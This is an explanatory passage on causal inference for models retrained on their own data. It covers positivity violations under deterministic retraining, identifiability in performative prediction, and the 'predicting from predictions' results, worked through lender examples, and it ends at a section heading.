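# The positivity problem in models retrained on their own data

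## What do positivity and retraining mean?

Organisations that use predictive models usually retrain them repeatedly on new data. On digital platforms, the interval can be a day or even an hour, according to *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). The deployed version often changes the data collected afterwards. Recommendations influence what people watch, traffic forecasts influence which road they take, and text from language models ends up in the training sets of later language models. How much a deployed version changed the later data is a causal question, and the usual methods for answering such questions from recorded data require positivity, also called overlap. Positivity holds when every option under comparison had some chance of occurring in every group in which the comparison has to be made. Retraining puts it at risk because earlier data normally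 determine which version is deployed.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a lender that charges applicants more interest when its model scores them as more likely to default. The extra interest makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have repaid a cheaper loan. Their defaults enter the records, and the next version of the model, fitted to those records, rates similar applicants as risky. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that the effect can also go the other way, since lower risk estimates lead to cheaper loans, which some risky-looking people then manage to repay. In both cases, the records show how many people defaulted, but not how many of those defaults the interest rate caused.

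### Causal effects, and a cell with nobody in it

Each applicant has two possible outcomes, one at the high rate and one at the low rate, but the lender sees only one of them, so the effect on a single person generally can't be known. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, instead use the average causal effect, which here is the default rate if everyone in a population got the high rate minus the default rate if everyone got the low one. Such an intervention is written do(A = a), meaning that someone sets the treatment A to the value a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. E[Y | do(A = a)] is the average outcome under that intervention, whereas E[Y | A = a] is the average among the people who happened to receive a.

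The two can differ a good deal. Take an invented lender with 1,000 applicants:

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income (600 applicants) | 45 defaults in 450 loans (10%) | 24 in 150 (16%) |
| Irregular income (400 applicants) | 20 in 100 (20%) | 90 in 300 (30%) |

Across both rows, 11.8% of low-rate borrowers default and 25.3% of high-rate borrowers, a gap of 13.5 points. But two thirds of the high-rate borrowers have irregular incomes, and people with irregular incomes default more at either rate. Income here is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The adjustment formula removes its influence by comparing within groups and then weighting each group by its share of the population:

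E[Y | do(A = a)] = Σₗ E[Y | A = a, L = l] × Pr(L = l)

If L is income, the low rate gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, and the high rate gives 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 30% = 21.6%. The effect is 7.6 percentage points, a little over half the raw gap.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the formula in three steps. They first split the population average of the outcome under *a* into group averages, which is plain arithmetic. They then replace each group average with the average among the members who actually received *a*. This second step is valid only if, within each group, the people who received *a* do not differ systematically from those who did not (exchangeability), and the group has members who could receive *a* (positivity). Finally, they replace hypothetical outcomes with recorded ones, since the two are the same for anyone who received *a*.

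Now suppose the lender charges every applicant with an irregular income the high rate. The bottom row becomes 0 loans at the low rate and 120 defaults in 400 at the high rate. The high-rate average is still 21.6%, but the low-rate average is now 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × (0 ÷ 0), which is undefined. If none of the 400 would default on a low-rate loan, the low-rate average is 6%; if all of them would, it is 46%. The effect of the high rate could therefore be anything from raising defaults by 15.6 percentage points to lowering them by 24.4, and adding more applicants under the same policy would not narrow that range.

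Software may not warn about an empty cell. A common alternative to the formula weights each person's outcome by the inverse of their propensity, the probability of receiving the treatment they received (450 ÷ 600 = 0.75 for a steady-income applicant at the low rate). This gives the same 7.6 points when all four cells are full. When one cell is empty, the calculation still runs, because nobody in the records has a propensity of zero, but it returns 15.6 points. Hernán and Robins show that such a contrast has no causal interpretation, because it compares different groups of people. Treating 15.6 points as the effect here amounts to assuming that no one with an irregular income would default on a low-rate loan.

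All of this also assumes no interference, meaning that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. Hernán and Robins give an example in which Hera's heart transplant upsets Zeus so much that he dies from his own transplant. The effect of a transplant on Zeus is then undefined until we specify whether Hera gets one too. Retraining also creates interference, because one borrower's default enters the training data, shifts the next version of the score, and so changes the rate another borrower pays.

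### Empty by rule or empty by chance

In symbols, positivity requires Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every treatment value a under comparison and every group l that occurs in the population. For a treatment on a continuous scale, such as an interest rate, a probability density replaces the probability (*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues*, 2025). The requirement covers only the variables the analysis must adjust for. If eye colour affects neither rates nor defaults, there is no need to check that blue-eyed applicants got both rates.

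A cell can be empty for two reasons. In a deterministic violation, the cell can never fill because the lender's policy forbids cheap loans to people with irregular incomes. In a stochastic violation, the policy allows such loans, but the sample happens to contain none. Zivich and colleagues connect this distinction to the one between identification and estimation. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Estimation means approximating that quantity from a finite sample. Deterministic violations prevent identification, while stochastic violations make estimation unstable or impossible with the sample at hand, a problem that a larger sample may fix.

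The records alone may not show which kind is present. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in four groups, one of which has 15 members, all treated. They describe two hypothetical populations that could have produced it. In one, people in that group cannot go untreated. In the other, each has a 1% chance of going untreated and the sample was "unlucky", although at that rate a group of 15 would have no untreated members about 86% of the time. Only outside knowledge can distinguish the two cases. A lender is better placed than most to do so because it can read its own pricing code, which an outside auditor usually cannot.

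Fitting a flexible model to the records does not solve a deterministic violation either. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives a counterexample in which everyone starts with a value of 0 or 1, treatment adds 1, and nobody in the recorded data receives treatment. A rule that predicts the starting value for the untreated and 0 for the treated fits every record perfectly, but it would be wrong for anyone who was treated, because their true value would be 1 or 2. A statistical model can extrapolate into an empty cell, but its predictions there depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the records.

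### A model that shifts its own data

Perdomo and colleagues gave the lender's loop its standard mathematical form, under the name performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. They replaced the fixed distribution with a map D, which takes a model's parameters θ (the numbers that training sets) to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying that model. For the lender, D(θ) describes the applicants and defaults when the model with parameters θ sets the interest rates. They note that D(θ) can be read causally, as the distribution under an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ.

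In each round of retraining, the developer deploys θₜ, collects data from D(θₜ), and takes as θₜ₊₁ the model with the smallest average loss on those data. A model is a stable point if retraining on the data it induces gives the same model.

Their smallest example is a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the model predicts ½ + θX, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias the coin would have without any model, and ε is how strongly the deployed prediction shifts the outcome in its own direction. Retraining with squared error turns θ into μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, starting from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, converging to the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Once we account for the model's own influence, however, the smallest error is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.333. The error there is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point, because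 the larger θ makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call reducing error by changing the outcomes "steering", as opposed to "learning".

The data at a stable point reveal little that helps with identification. A coin with μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, which the model doesn't influence at all, produces the same data there as a coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the deployed model, but in general give no information about how any other model would perform if deployed.

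Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature bounded away from zero) and D(θ) changes little enough as θ changes. Outside those conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. No stable point exists because the outcome jumps as the prediction crosses ½. A continuous response would have guaranteed a stable point, but not that retraining would reach it. In another of their examples, the outcome varies continuously with the model and 0 is a stable point, yet retraining that starts anywhere else alternates between 1 and −1. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a published forecast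 can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. For machine learning models, however, a single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to compute when predictions strongly influence the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore looks for stable mixtures of models.

The framework assumes that the map is stateless, meaning that the same model induces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. That is hard to believe for a lender, because people who defaulted last year are poorer this year, whichever version of the model now scores them.

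### The loop drawn over time

A causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, can represent retraining without the stateless assumption. The graph divides time into periods. At the start of each period, the lender has a history, which consists of all data and all versions up to that moment. An arrow runs from the history to the new version, because the retraining rule, the procedure that turns a history into the next version, takes the history as its input. Another arrow runs from the version to the next data, because the version sets the rates. A third runs directly from earlier data to the next data, because debts, habits and local economies persist. A recession or a change in the law is an outside shock, with an arrow into the data and no arrow from the model into the shock. The new data and the version then join the history,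 and the pattern repeats.

The feedback effect is the effect of the model version on the next data, shown by the arrow between them. The history confounds this effect, as income did in the table, because it influences both which version the lender deploys and what the next data would have looked like anyway. The adjustment formula therefore applies with the history in place of L, and positivity requires that each version of interest had a non-zero probability after the same history. A deterministic retraining rule violates this requirement because it always produces the same version from a given history.

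Cheng and colleagues write the same structure as a pair of equations, with xₜ for what users consume and uₜ for what the platform does:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

The function g represents the platform's influence, f represents the past's direct influence, and ξₜ is the shock. Only the most recent period is assumed to matter directly, which keeps the history manageable. Without an assumption like this, the history grows with every round, and the more variables an analyst has to adjust for, the less likely it is that every combination of them occurs with every action. Without f, the system has no direct path from past data to next data, as in Perdomo's stateless map.

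### Three different treatments

Researchers who study "the effect of the model" may mean any of three treatments, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

The narrowest intervention sets one prediction for one person. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for people with features x if their predicted score Ŷ were set to ŷ, whatever score the model would have given them. They assume that the mix of applicants stays fixed and that the model affects a person only through that person's own score. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) both call this restricted setting outcome performativity. The units are people, so data are plentiful. Positivity requires that applicants with identical features could have received different scores, which a fixed scoring formula never allows.

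A second possible treatment is the deployment of one model version to a whole population, written do(θ) in performative prediction. Its effect includes everything that follows from the deployment, such as applicants rearranging their finances to raise their scores or no longer applying. Interference between applicants is no longer a problem, because the unit is the whole population. But each deployment gives only one observation, so a lender that serves a single market and retrains weekly has 52 observations a year, however many loans it makes.

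A retraining rule can also be followed over many rounds. For example, one rule might retrain the model every week on the latest loans, while another keeps the first version for a year. Medical statisticians call this kind of rule a dynamic treatment regime. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) defines it as a sequence of decision rules, each of which takes a patient's history so far and returns a treatment. The tutorial's positivity condition requires every admissible treatment to have a positive probability at every decision point, after any history that can occur. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives a weaker condition that is enough for evaluating one particular rule. If a history is possible both under that rule and in the observed process, any treatment that can follow it under the rule must also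 be able to follow it in the observed process.

The lender's current rule meets this condition trivially. Its consequences are what happened, which Zivich and colleagues call the natural course. An alternative rule is less likely to meet the condition, because fewer histories agree with it after each decision. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* cites a study of sepsis treatment that began with 3,855 patients, of whom the equivalent of only a few dozen had received care in line with the regime under evaluation. A lender with one market starts with only one history, compared with the thousands in that study.

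## Why does deterministic retraining hide the effect of deploying a model?

Let R(h) be the version that a deterministic retraining rule produces from a history h. Then

Pr(version = v | history = h) = 1 if v = R(h), and 0 otherwise.

With histories as the groups, the adjustment formula for version v is

E[Y | do(version = v)] = Σₕ E[Y | version = v, history = h] × Pr(history = h)

Y could be next month's default rate, for example. Every history that leads to a version other than v contributes an undefined term, because v has never followed that history. In the lender's table of interest rates, one cell out of four was empty. A table with histories as rows and versions as columns has only one filled cell per row, so no row allows a comparison between versions.

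Suppose the lender deploys a strict version after any month in which more than 10% of borrowers default, and a lenient version after any other month. Suppose also that defaults average 12% under the strict version and 8% under the lenient one. Without the strict version, the default rate in those months might still have been 12%, because bad months tend to follow bad months. It might also have been 20%, in which case the strict version reduced defaults, or 8%, in which case it increased them.

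### Two worlds with the same data

A small linear model shows how complete the problem is. Let x be how far a region's default rate is above its usual level, and u how far the deployed model raises interest rates above theirs:

xₜ = a·xₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

uₜ = 0.5·xₜ

These are the equations of Cheng and colleagues with straight lines for all the functions and no memory in the platform's rule. The number a is the direct influence of past defaults, b is the feedback effect, and ξₜ is the shock. Substituting the rule into the first equation gives

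xₜ = (a + 0.5b)·xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

so the data depend on a and b only through the sum a + 0.5b. In a world with feedback, a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the sum is 0.7. In a world without feedback, a = 0.7 and b = 0, and the sum is again 0.7. If the shocks and the starting point have the same distribution in both worlds, so do all the data. The worlds differ only in what happens when someone overrides the rule, as the table shows for x = 10.

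| Value of u after x = 10 | Expected next x with feedback | Expected next x without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the rule) | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 6 (set from outside) | 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 0 (set from outside) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 7 + 0 = 7 |

Raising u by 1 raises the next x by 0.4 in one world and has no effect in the other. Many other worlds also fit, including a = 0.9 and b = −0.4, where higher interest rates reduce defaults. If the lender knows only that a is between 0 and 1, b could be anything from −0.6 to 1.4.

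More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate a from b. With weekly retraining and independent shocks of constant variance, the standard error on 0.7 is about 0.1 after a year and 0.01 after a century, but the range for b barely narrows. A regression of xₜ on both xₜ₋₁ and uₜ₋₁ has no unique solution, so the answer depends on the software. A program that drops u returns b = 0, and one that drops x returns b = 1.4. A program that picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients returns a = 0.56 and b = 0.28, which are not the true values in either world.

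The difference matters when the lender considers another rule, because it can't tell from its existing records which world it is in. Suppose it reacts more strongly and sets u = 1.5x. Without feedback, 70% of each shock still carries over to the next round. With feedback, the carry-over becomes 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.1, so every shock grows by 10% a round and defaults keep rising.

The problem is that u never moves separately from x, however much it varies. Shocks move x all the time, and u moves with it. Knowing the exact rule does not help, since the calculation above already used u = 0.5x.

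Assuming a shape for the effects can help if the rule has a different shape. Suppose u jumps from 0 to 1 when x rises above zero, while the direct influence of past defaults is known to be linear. Then any jump in the next x at that threshold must come from u. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* proves that it can identify an average effect for the whole population under mild assumptions about the distributions of the data. In the linear loop, the rule and the direct influence are both linear, so there is no such jump.

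### A perfect fit with the wrong answer

Leihao Chen (2026), in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*, gives an example similar to the retraining loop. In retraining terms, the history is a standard normal variable, the model version equals the history, and the outcome is their sum plus standard normal noise. The history is the only confounder and is fully recorded, so the causal graph permits adjusting for it.

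In the records, version and history are always equal, so an analyst could write the expected outcome as twice the version or as the version plus the history, and both formulas would fit every record equally well. If someone sets the version to 3, the history still averages 0, so the outcome has mean 3 and variance 2. Adjustment with "twice the version" gives mean 6 and variance 1. Adjustment with "version plus history" gives the right answer, but the analyst can't tell from the data which formula is correct.

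Every recorded pair of history and version is on a diagonal, so the data contain no combinations off it. Checking each variable separately would not reveal this gap, because both range over the whole number line. For continuous variables, positivity therefore requires that any set of (history, version) pairs with zero probability in the recorded distribution also has zero probability when the history and the version are drawn independently. The set of pairs off the diagonal violates this condition, because it has zero probability in the records but independent draws almost always land in it.

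### Functional variables

*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) gives a general theory of graphs that contain deterministic steps. In this theory, a variable is functional if its direct causes fully determine it, so that each of its conditional probabilities is 0 or 1. The analyst doesn't need to know the function. For example, the legal driving age depends functionally on the country, even for someone who doesn't know any country's limit. Under deterministic retraining, the model version depends functionally on the history.

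Their Proposition 5 applies to any treatment with a causal path to the outcome that does not pass through another treatment. The treatment's effect is not identifiable unless the assumptions guarantee that every value of the treatment has a positive probability. The proof constructs two models in which the treatment never takes a certain value x*. If it did, the next variable on the path would almost certainly take a particular value in one model and almost certainly would not in the other. The models are otherwise identical. Because x* never occurs, both generate the same data, but do(x*) has different effects in the two models.

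This proposition covers any version that no history produces. It does not cover a version that the lender deploys after some histories but not others, because that version has a positive probability overall, but the same construction works for each history that never leads to the version. If history h never leads to version v, two models that differ only in what would follow h and v together generate the same data, but their predictions for do(v) differ by Pr(h) times the gap between them at that pair.

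Many identification theorems avoid such cases by assuming that every combination of observed values has a positive probability. Chen and Darwiche point out that this assumption can contradict a functional dependency. Suppose an analyst assumes that the version is a fixed function of the history, but also that two versions each have a positive probability after every history. No causal model satisfies both assumptions. The effect then counts as identifiable, because no two models that satisfy the assumptions give it different values, even though it is not well defined.

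Chen and Darwiche show that such contradictions cannot arise if no single positivity assumption mentions both a functional variable and a set of variables that intercepts every path to it from the non-functional ones. The assumption Pr(version) > 0 meets this condition, but Pr(version | full history) > 0 does not, and it is false when the rule is deterministic. Pr(version | last month's default rate) > 0 can still be true if the rule also uses older data.

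### Independent, although one causes the other

Independence in a causal graph is normally tested with d-separation, which says that two variables are independent given a set of other variables if that set blocks every path between them. Functional variables create further independences, which a stronger test, D-separation with a capital D, takes into account. Chen and Darwiche carry out this test by first adding to the set any functional variable whose direct causes are all in it. They repeat this step until there is nothing left to add, then apply the ordinary test.

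When retraining is deterministic, the history determines the model version. Once we know the history, the version adds no information about the next data. The two are therefore independent given the history, even though the causal graph has an arrow from the version to the next data. In the linear loop, uₜ₋₁ is a constant given xₜ₋₁, and a constant is independent of everything. The same happens with single predictions when a fixed formula computes a score from an applicant's features. An analyst who took this independence as evidence that deployment has no effect would reach the same conclusion whether b was 0 or 0.4.

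### Where determinism helps

Determinism in the right place can also make an effect easier to identify. Suppose a credit bureau computes a grade from each applicant's file. The lender bases the interest rate partly on the grade. The grade also affects defaults directly, because other lenders use it to decide whether to offer credit. An analyst has the files, the rates and the defaults, but not the grades.

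If there is an element of chance in the grade, it is a hidden confounder and the effect of the interest rate is not identifiable. But if the grade is a fixed function of the file, two applicants with the same file must have the same grade. Comparing applicants with the same file then removes the confounding, even though the analyst has never seen a grade and does not know how the bureau computes it. Chen and Darwiche give an abstract example of this kind, in which the effect becomes

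Pr(y | do(x)) = Σₐ Pr(a) × Pr(y | a, x)

with a for the file, x for the rate and y for the outcome. The rate itself must still vary among applicants with the same file. Determinism in the grade helps, but determinism in the rate would make the effect unidentifiable again.

Functional elimination removes a functional variable from the graph by drawing an arrow from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects, then deleting it. In equations, it replaces the variable with its function wherever the variable appears. Eliminating a hidden functional variable never changes whether an effect is identifiable. For an observed one, Chen and Darwiche prove this only if its direct causes are also observed, no positivity assumption involves it, and it is neither a treatment nor an outcome. Under those conditions, the analyst does not need to measure the variable, which is useful when measuring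 it is expensive or intrusive.

The theorem does not apply to a deployed version, because a deployed version is a treatment. Eliminating the version anyway would leave nothing to intervene on. In the linear loop, eliminating u gives xₜ = 0.7·xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ, which describes the data perfectly but no longer separates a from b.

Another theorem applies when the only positivity assumption is that every treatment value occurs at some point. In that case, knowing that a variable is functional helps exactly as much as recording the hidden functional variables whose direct causes are already recorded. The lender already records its own model versions, so knowing that they follow deterministically from the history gives it nothing extra.

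Other kinds of knowledge can sometimes identify the effect. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) treats any outside information as a restriction on the set of possible models, and the effect is identified if all the remaining models agree on it. One of its examples is the knowledge that a variable has no influence in certain situations. In the linear loop, knowing a would be enough. If data from a comparable region that the model does not serve showed that a = 0.5, then b would have to be 0.4. That inference would be only as reliable as the assumption that the two regions are comparable.

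### Positivity in the do-calculus

The standard tool for deciding whether a graph identifies an effect is Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(...). The first rule adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or removes an intervention. Each applies only when the graph meets a certain condition. If repeated use of the rules removes every do, we can compute the resulting formula from recorded data.

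The conditions on the graph are not enough by themselves. Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* with two models that share a graph and produce identical data. We can picture their abstract example with switches and lamps. A hidden coin sets two switches either both to 0 or both to 1. Two lamps then respond to the switches and to another hidden coin. In one model, the lamps match 5/9 of the time when the right-hand switch is at 0 and 4/9 of the time when it is at 1, and the left-hand switch doesn't affect how often they match. In the other model, only the left-hand switch affects how often they match, with the same probabilities.

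Since the switches always agree, observation can't show which one matters. But if someone sets the left switch to 0 and the right switch to 1, the lamps match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. (Kivva and colleagues print these numbers as the probability that both outcomes are 0, but by their equations that probability is half as large, 2/9 or 5/18.) The effect still counts as identifiable under the do-calculus, but the resulting formula conditions on the positions of both switches, so it is undefined when they are set differently. In the linear loop, xₜ₋₁ and uₜ₋₁ are like the two switches.

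The simplest remedy is strict positivity, which requires every combination of observed values to have a positive probability. Kivva and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, due to Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, under which the rules still hold. It requires every combination of treatment values to have a positive probability given the treatments' observed direct causes that are not themselves treatments. In retraining, the observed direct cause of the version is the history, so the weaker condition becomes Pr(version | history) > 0, which a deterministic rule violates.

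Some derivations need positivity simply because they divide by a probability. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) discusses an effect that is a ratio of two unidentifiable quantities. The ratio is identifiable because the part that can't be determined from the data is a factor of both quantities, so it cancels. The cancellation would not be valid if that factor could be zero.

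All these conditions are sufficient, and failing a sufficient condition does not prove that an effect is unidentifiable. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) describes the search for necessary positivity conditions as an open problem. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies what positivity corresponds to in the graph when strict positivity fails. Leihao Chen gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single use of two of the three rules, if the result must hold whichever of the equally good fits the analyst picks. The linear loop does not depend on solving this problem, because the two worlds already prove that the effect is not identifiable.

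### Many rounds of retraining

A lender may also want to know the consequences of a whole sequence of versions. The usual method is the g-formula of the epidemiologist James Robins, which applies adjustment round by round. For two rounds, let h be the starting history, x the data that follow version v₁, and Y the outcome after version v₂. Then

E[Y | do(v₁, v₂)] = Σₕ Σₓ E[Y | h, v₁, x, v₂] × Pr(x | h, v₁) × Pr(h)

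The model version v₁ affects the data x, which then influence the choice of v₂. Ignoring x would leave the effect of v₂ confounded, while holding x fixed would remove the part of v₁'s effect that passes through x. The g-formula avoids both errors by weighting each possible x by how likely it is after v₁.

The formula requires exchangeability in every round. It also requires sequential positivity, which means that v₁ must be possible after every starting history, and v₂ must be possible after every combination of h and x that can occur under v₁. Two possible versions over ten rounds give 1,024 possible sequences, but a deterministic rule produces only one of them for any given course of the data.

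Evaluating one particular alternative rule requires only that each choice it makes be possible in the observed process. If the lender's current rule is deterministic, no rule that departs from it meets this condition. To meet the condition, another deterministic rule must choose the same version as the current rule after the starting history, because no other version ever follows that history in the records. The next data then have the same distribution under both rules, so the same argument applies in every later round. A rule that chooses versions at random fails in the first round in which it could choose more than one version.

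### What has to be adjusted for

Positivity only has to hold given the variables that need adjustment. These results assume that the analyst must adjust for the full history, because any part of it might affect the next data directly, but fewer variables may be enough. Leihao Chen's version of the adjustment theorem requires overlap between the treatment and the chosen adjustment set, not everything on record. Chen and Darwiche likewise require only Pr(X | Z) > 0 when adjusting for Z is enough to remove confounding. The full history can completely determine the model version even when Z does not.

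Suppose that past defaults affect future defaults only through the debts that households still carry, and that the lender records these debts, m, before the new interest rates take effect. Debts follow defaults, but with some randomness of their own:

mₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + νₜ₋₁

xₜ = a·mₜ₋₁ + b·uₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

The rule is still uₜ₋₁ = 0.5·xₜ₋₁, so the full history determines u. But the analyst now has to adjust only for m, and the same m occurs with different values of u because of the random term ν. When debts are one unit higher than past defaults would suggest, the next x is higher by 0.5 in the world with feedback and by 0.7 in the one without. The analyst can find a from the size of this increase, and then b from the known sum a + 0.5b = 0.7.

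*Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (Pitts, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses similar reasoning in medicine. Earlier work had found a 31% higher risk of diagnosed behavioural disorders in children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed during pregnancy. It was unclear whether surgery or anaesthesia was responsible, since the mothers had either both or neither. Pitts and colleagues analyse about 16.8 million deliveries recorded by Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They assume that surgery affects the child only through recorded events, such as infections, long hospital stays and premature birth, and that anaesthesia does not affect those events.

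Under these assumptions, they can estimate what anaesthesia without surgery would do, although no mother in the data experienced it. They group the outcomes of children whose mothers had the operation by combination of events, then weight each group by how often that combination happens to mothers who did not have the operation. They call the assumptions strong and do not claim to have fully overcome the problem in practice.

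For a retraining lender, the corresponding assumption is that whatever it leaves out of the adjustment affects the next data only through the model version. Shocks and a retraining rule with a long memory can then make the version vary without an experiment, for example if the rule still uses loans from three years ago that no longer affect today's borrowers. But the lender cannot confirm from its records that those loans have no direct effect. The full history determines the version, so a direct effect of the old loans and an effect that passes through the version can produce the same data.

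## Can data from one fixed model separate the effect of its predictions from that of its inputs?

A lender that uses one version of its model for a year has made only one deployment, but it may have scored thousands of applicants. Positivity also fails among these applicants, because those with identical inputs always get the same score. This makes it hard to learn from their records how a score affects the person who receives it.

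Mendler-Dünner and colleagues represent this situation with a causal graph. Arrows run from the inputs X to the prediction Ŷ, from the prediction to the outcome Y, and directly from the inputs to the outcome. A steady income, for example, leads to a lower predicted risk and so to a cheaper loan, but it would also make an expensive loan easier to repay. In equations,

Ŷ = f(X)

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise

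where f is the deployed version and the noise averages zero. The quantity of interest is

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] = g(x, ŷ)

With a fixed mix of applicants and no interference, a lender that knew g could forecast a new version's results before deploying it by computing each applicant's new score and putting it into g.

### Why the predictions need to be on record

Suppose the lender has kept only inputs and outcomes, and that a prediction adds α times its own value to the outcome, so that Y = g₁(X) + α·Ŷ + noise. The best model it can fit to data from the old version is g₁(x) + α·f_old(x). Under a new version, the average outcome becomes g₁(x) + α·f_new(x). With squared error, the extra loss from the change of version is

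α² × E[(f_old(X) − f_new(X))²]

Proposition 1 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extends this to other loss functions. If the curvature of the loss always lies between k and K, the extra loss lies between k/2 and K/2 times the same expression. For squared error, k and K are both 2. If α is 0.5 and the two versions differ by 10 percentage points for every applicant, every forecast is off by 5 points, however many past loans the lender has.

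The extra loss is zero only if predictions have no effect or the two versions make the same predictions. Successive versions make the same predictions at a stable point, so a model that ignores feedback can look accurate until the lender switches to a different kind of model.

An analyst who has the predictions as well as the inputs can fit the outcome to both, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call "predicting from predictions". They point out that benchmark datasets rarely include the deployed model's predictions. A lender can recompute deterministic scores later only if it has kept the old model and the exact inputs.

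### Why a record is not enough

When the version is deterministic, every recorded prediction equals f(x). Consider the function

h(x, ŷ) = g(x, f(x))

which ignores the value of ŷ supplied to it. It fits the records exactly as well as the true g does, but it implies that changing a prediction would change nothing. Proposition 3 of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concludes that g is not identifiable from data collected under a deterministic version, as long as predictions do affect outcomes and can take more than one value. For the proof, they construct a new version that gives each person a different prediction, chosen so that the outcome changes. The true g forecasts the change and h does not.

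Proposition 3 allows g to be any function. Randomizing the predictions would remove the problem without restricting g, but lenders are rarely free to do that. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also give two sets of restrictions on g under which a deterministic version of the model is enough. Both require g to be separable, meaning it is the sum of one term for the inputs and another for the prediction. A given change in the prediction then has the same effect on everyone.

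### A predictor more complex than the direct effect

One way to separate the two terms is to rely on a difference in their shapes. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the direct effect of the input is a straight line and the deployed version has a quadratic term:

Y = a·x + b·ŷ + noise

ŷ = 0.5·x + c·x²

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the average outcome at each x:

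(a + 0.5b)·x + b·c·x²

Say c = 0.1 and the records show an average outcome of 0.7x + 0.04x². Only the prediction can have produced the x² term, so the effect of the prediction, b, must be 0.04 ÷ 0.1 = 0.4, and a must be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

When c = 0, the curve disappears and the records show only 0.7x. The values a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 still fit, but so do a = 0.7 and b = 0, as in the linear loop.

Proposition 5 generalises the example. Suppose the direct effect g₁ belongs to a known family of functions, such as all straight lines, and any weighted sum of members is also a member. Suppose also that the prediction enters linearly, with coefficient b. Then g is identifiable if the deployed version is not proportional to any member of the family. The argument is short. If another pair g₁′ and b′ fitted the same records, then

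(b − b′)·f(x) = g₁′(x) − g₁(x)

for every x. The right-hand side is a member of the family, so f would be proportional to a member unless b = b′.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call a version that meets this condition overparameterized, and they expect the condition to hold often because modern models are large. But the condition concerns the function the model computes, and a network with a billion parameters can still compute a nearly linear one.

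Training also tends to bring the version closer to a multiple of the direct effect. At a stable point where the model fits the average outcome perfectly, f(x) = g₁(x) + b·f(x), so f(x) = g₁(x) ÷ (1 − b). The version is then exactly proportional to the direct effect, and the condition fails however many parameters the model has.

The result also depends heavily on knowing the right family for the direct effect. If the direct effect includes a slight curve, k·x², an analyst who assumes a straight line will estimate b + k/c instead of b. With k = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the estimate is too high by 0.1. With c = 0.01, it is too high by 1, more than twice the true effect. The records above could even come from a world where predictions have no effect and the direct effect is 0.7x + 0.04x².

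Without separability, the data can't separate the two effects even if the direct effect is known to be a straight line. The same records fit a = 0.6 if one unit of prediction raises the outcome by 0.2 for people with x near 0, by 0.3 for people at x = 5, and by suitable amounts in between. They fit any other value of a with a similar pattern of amounts.

### Predictions in a few categories

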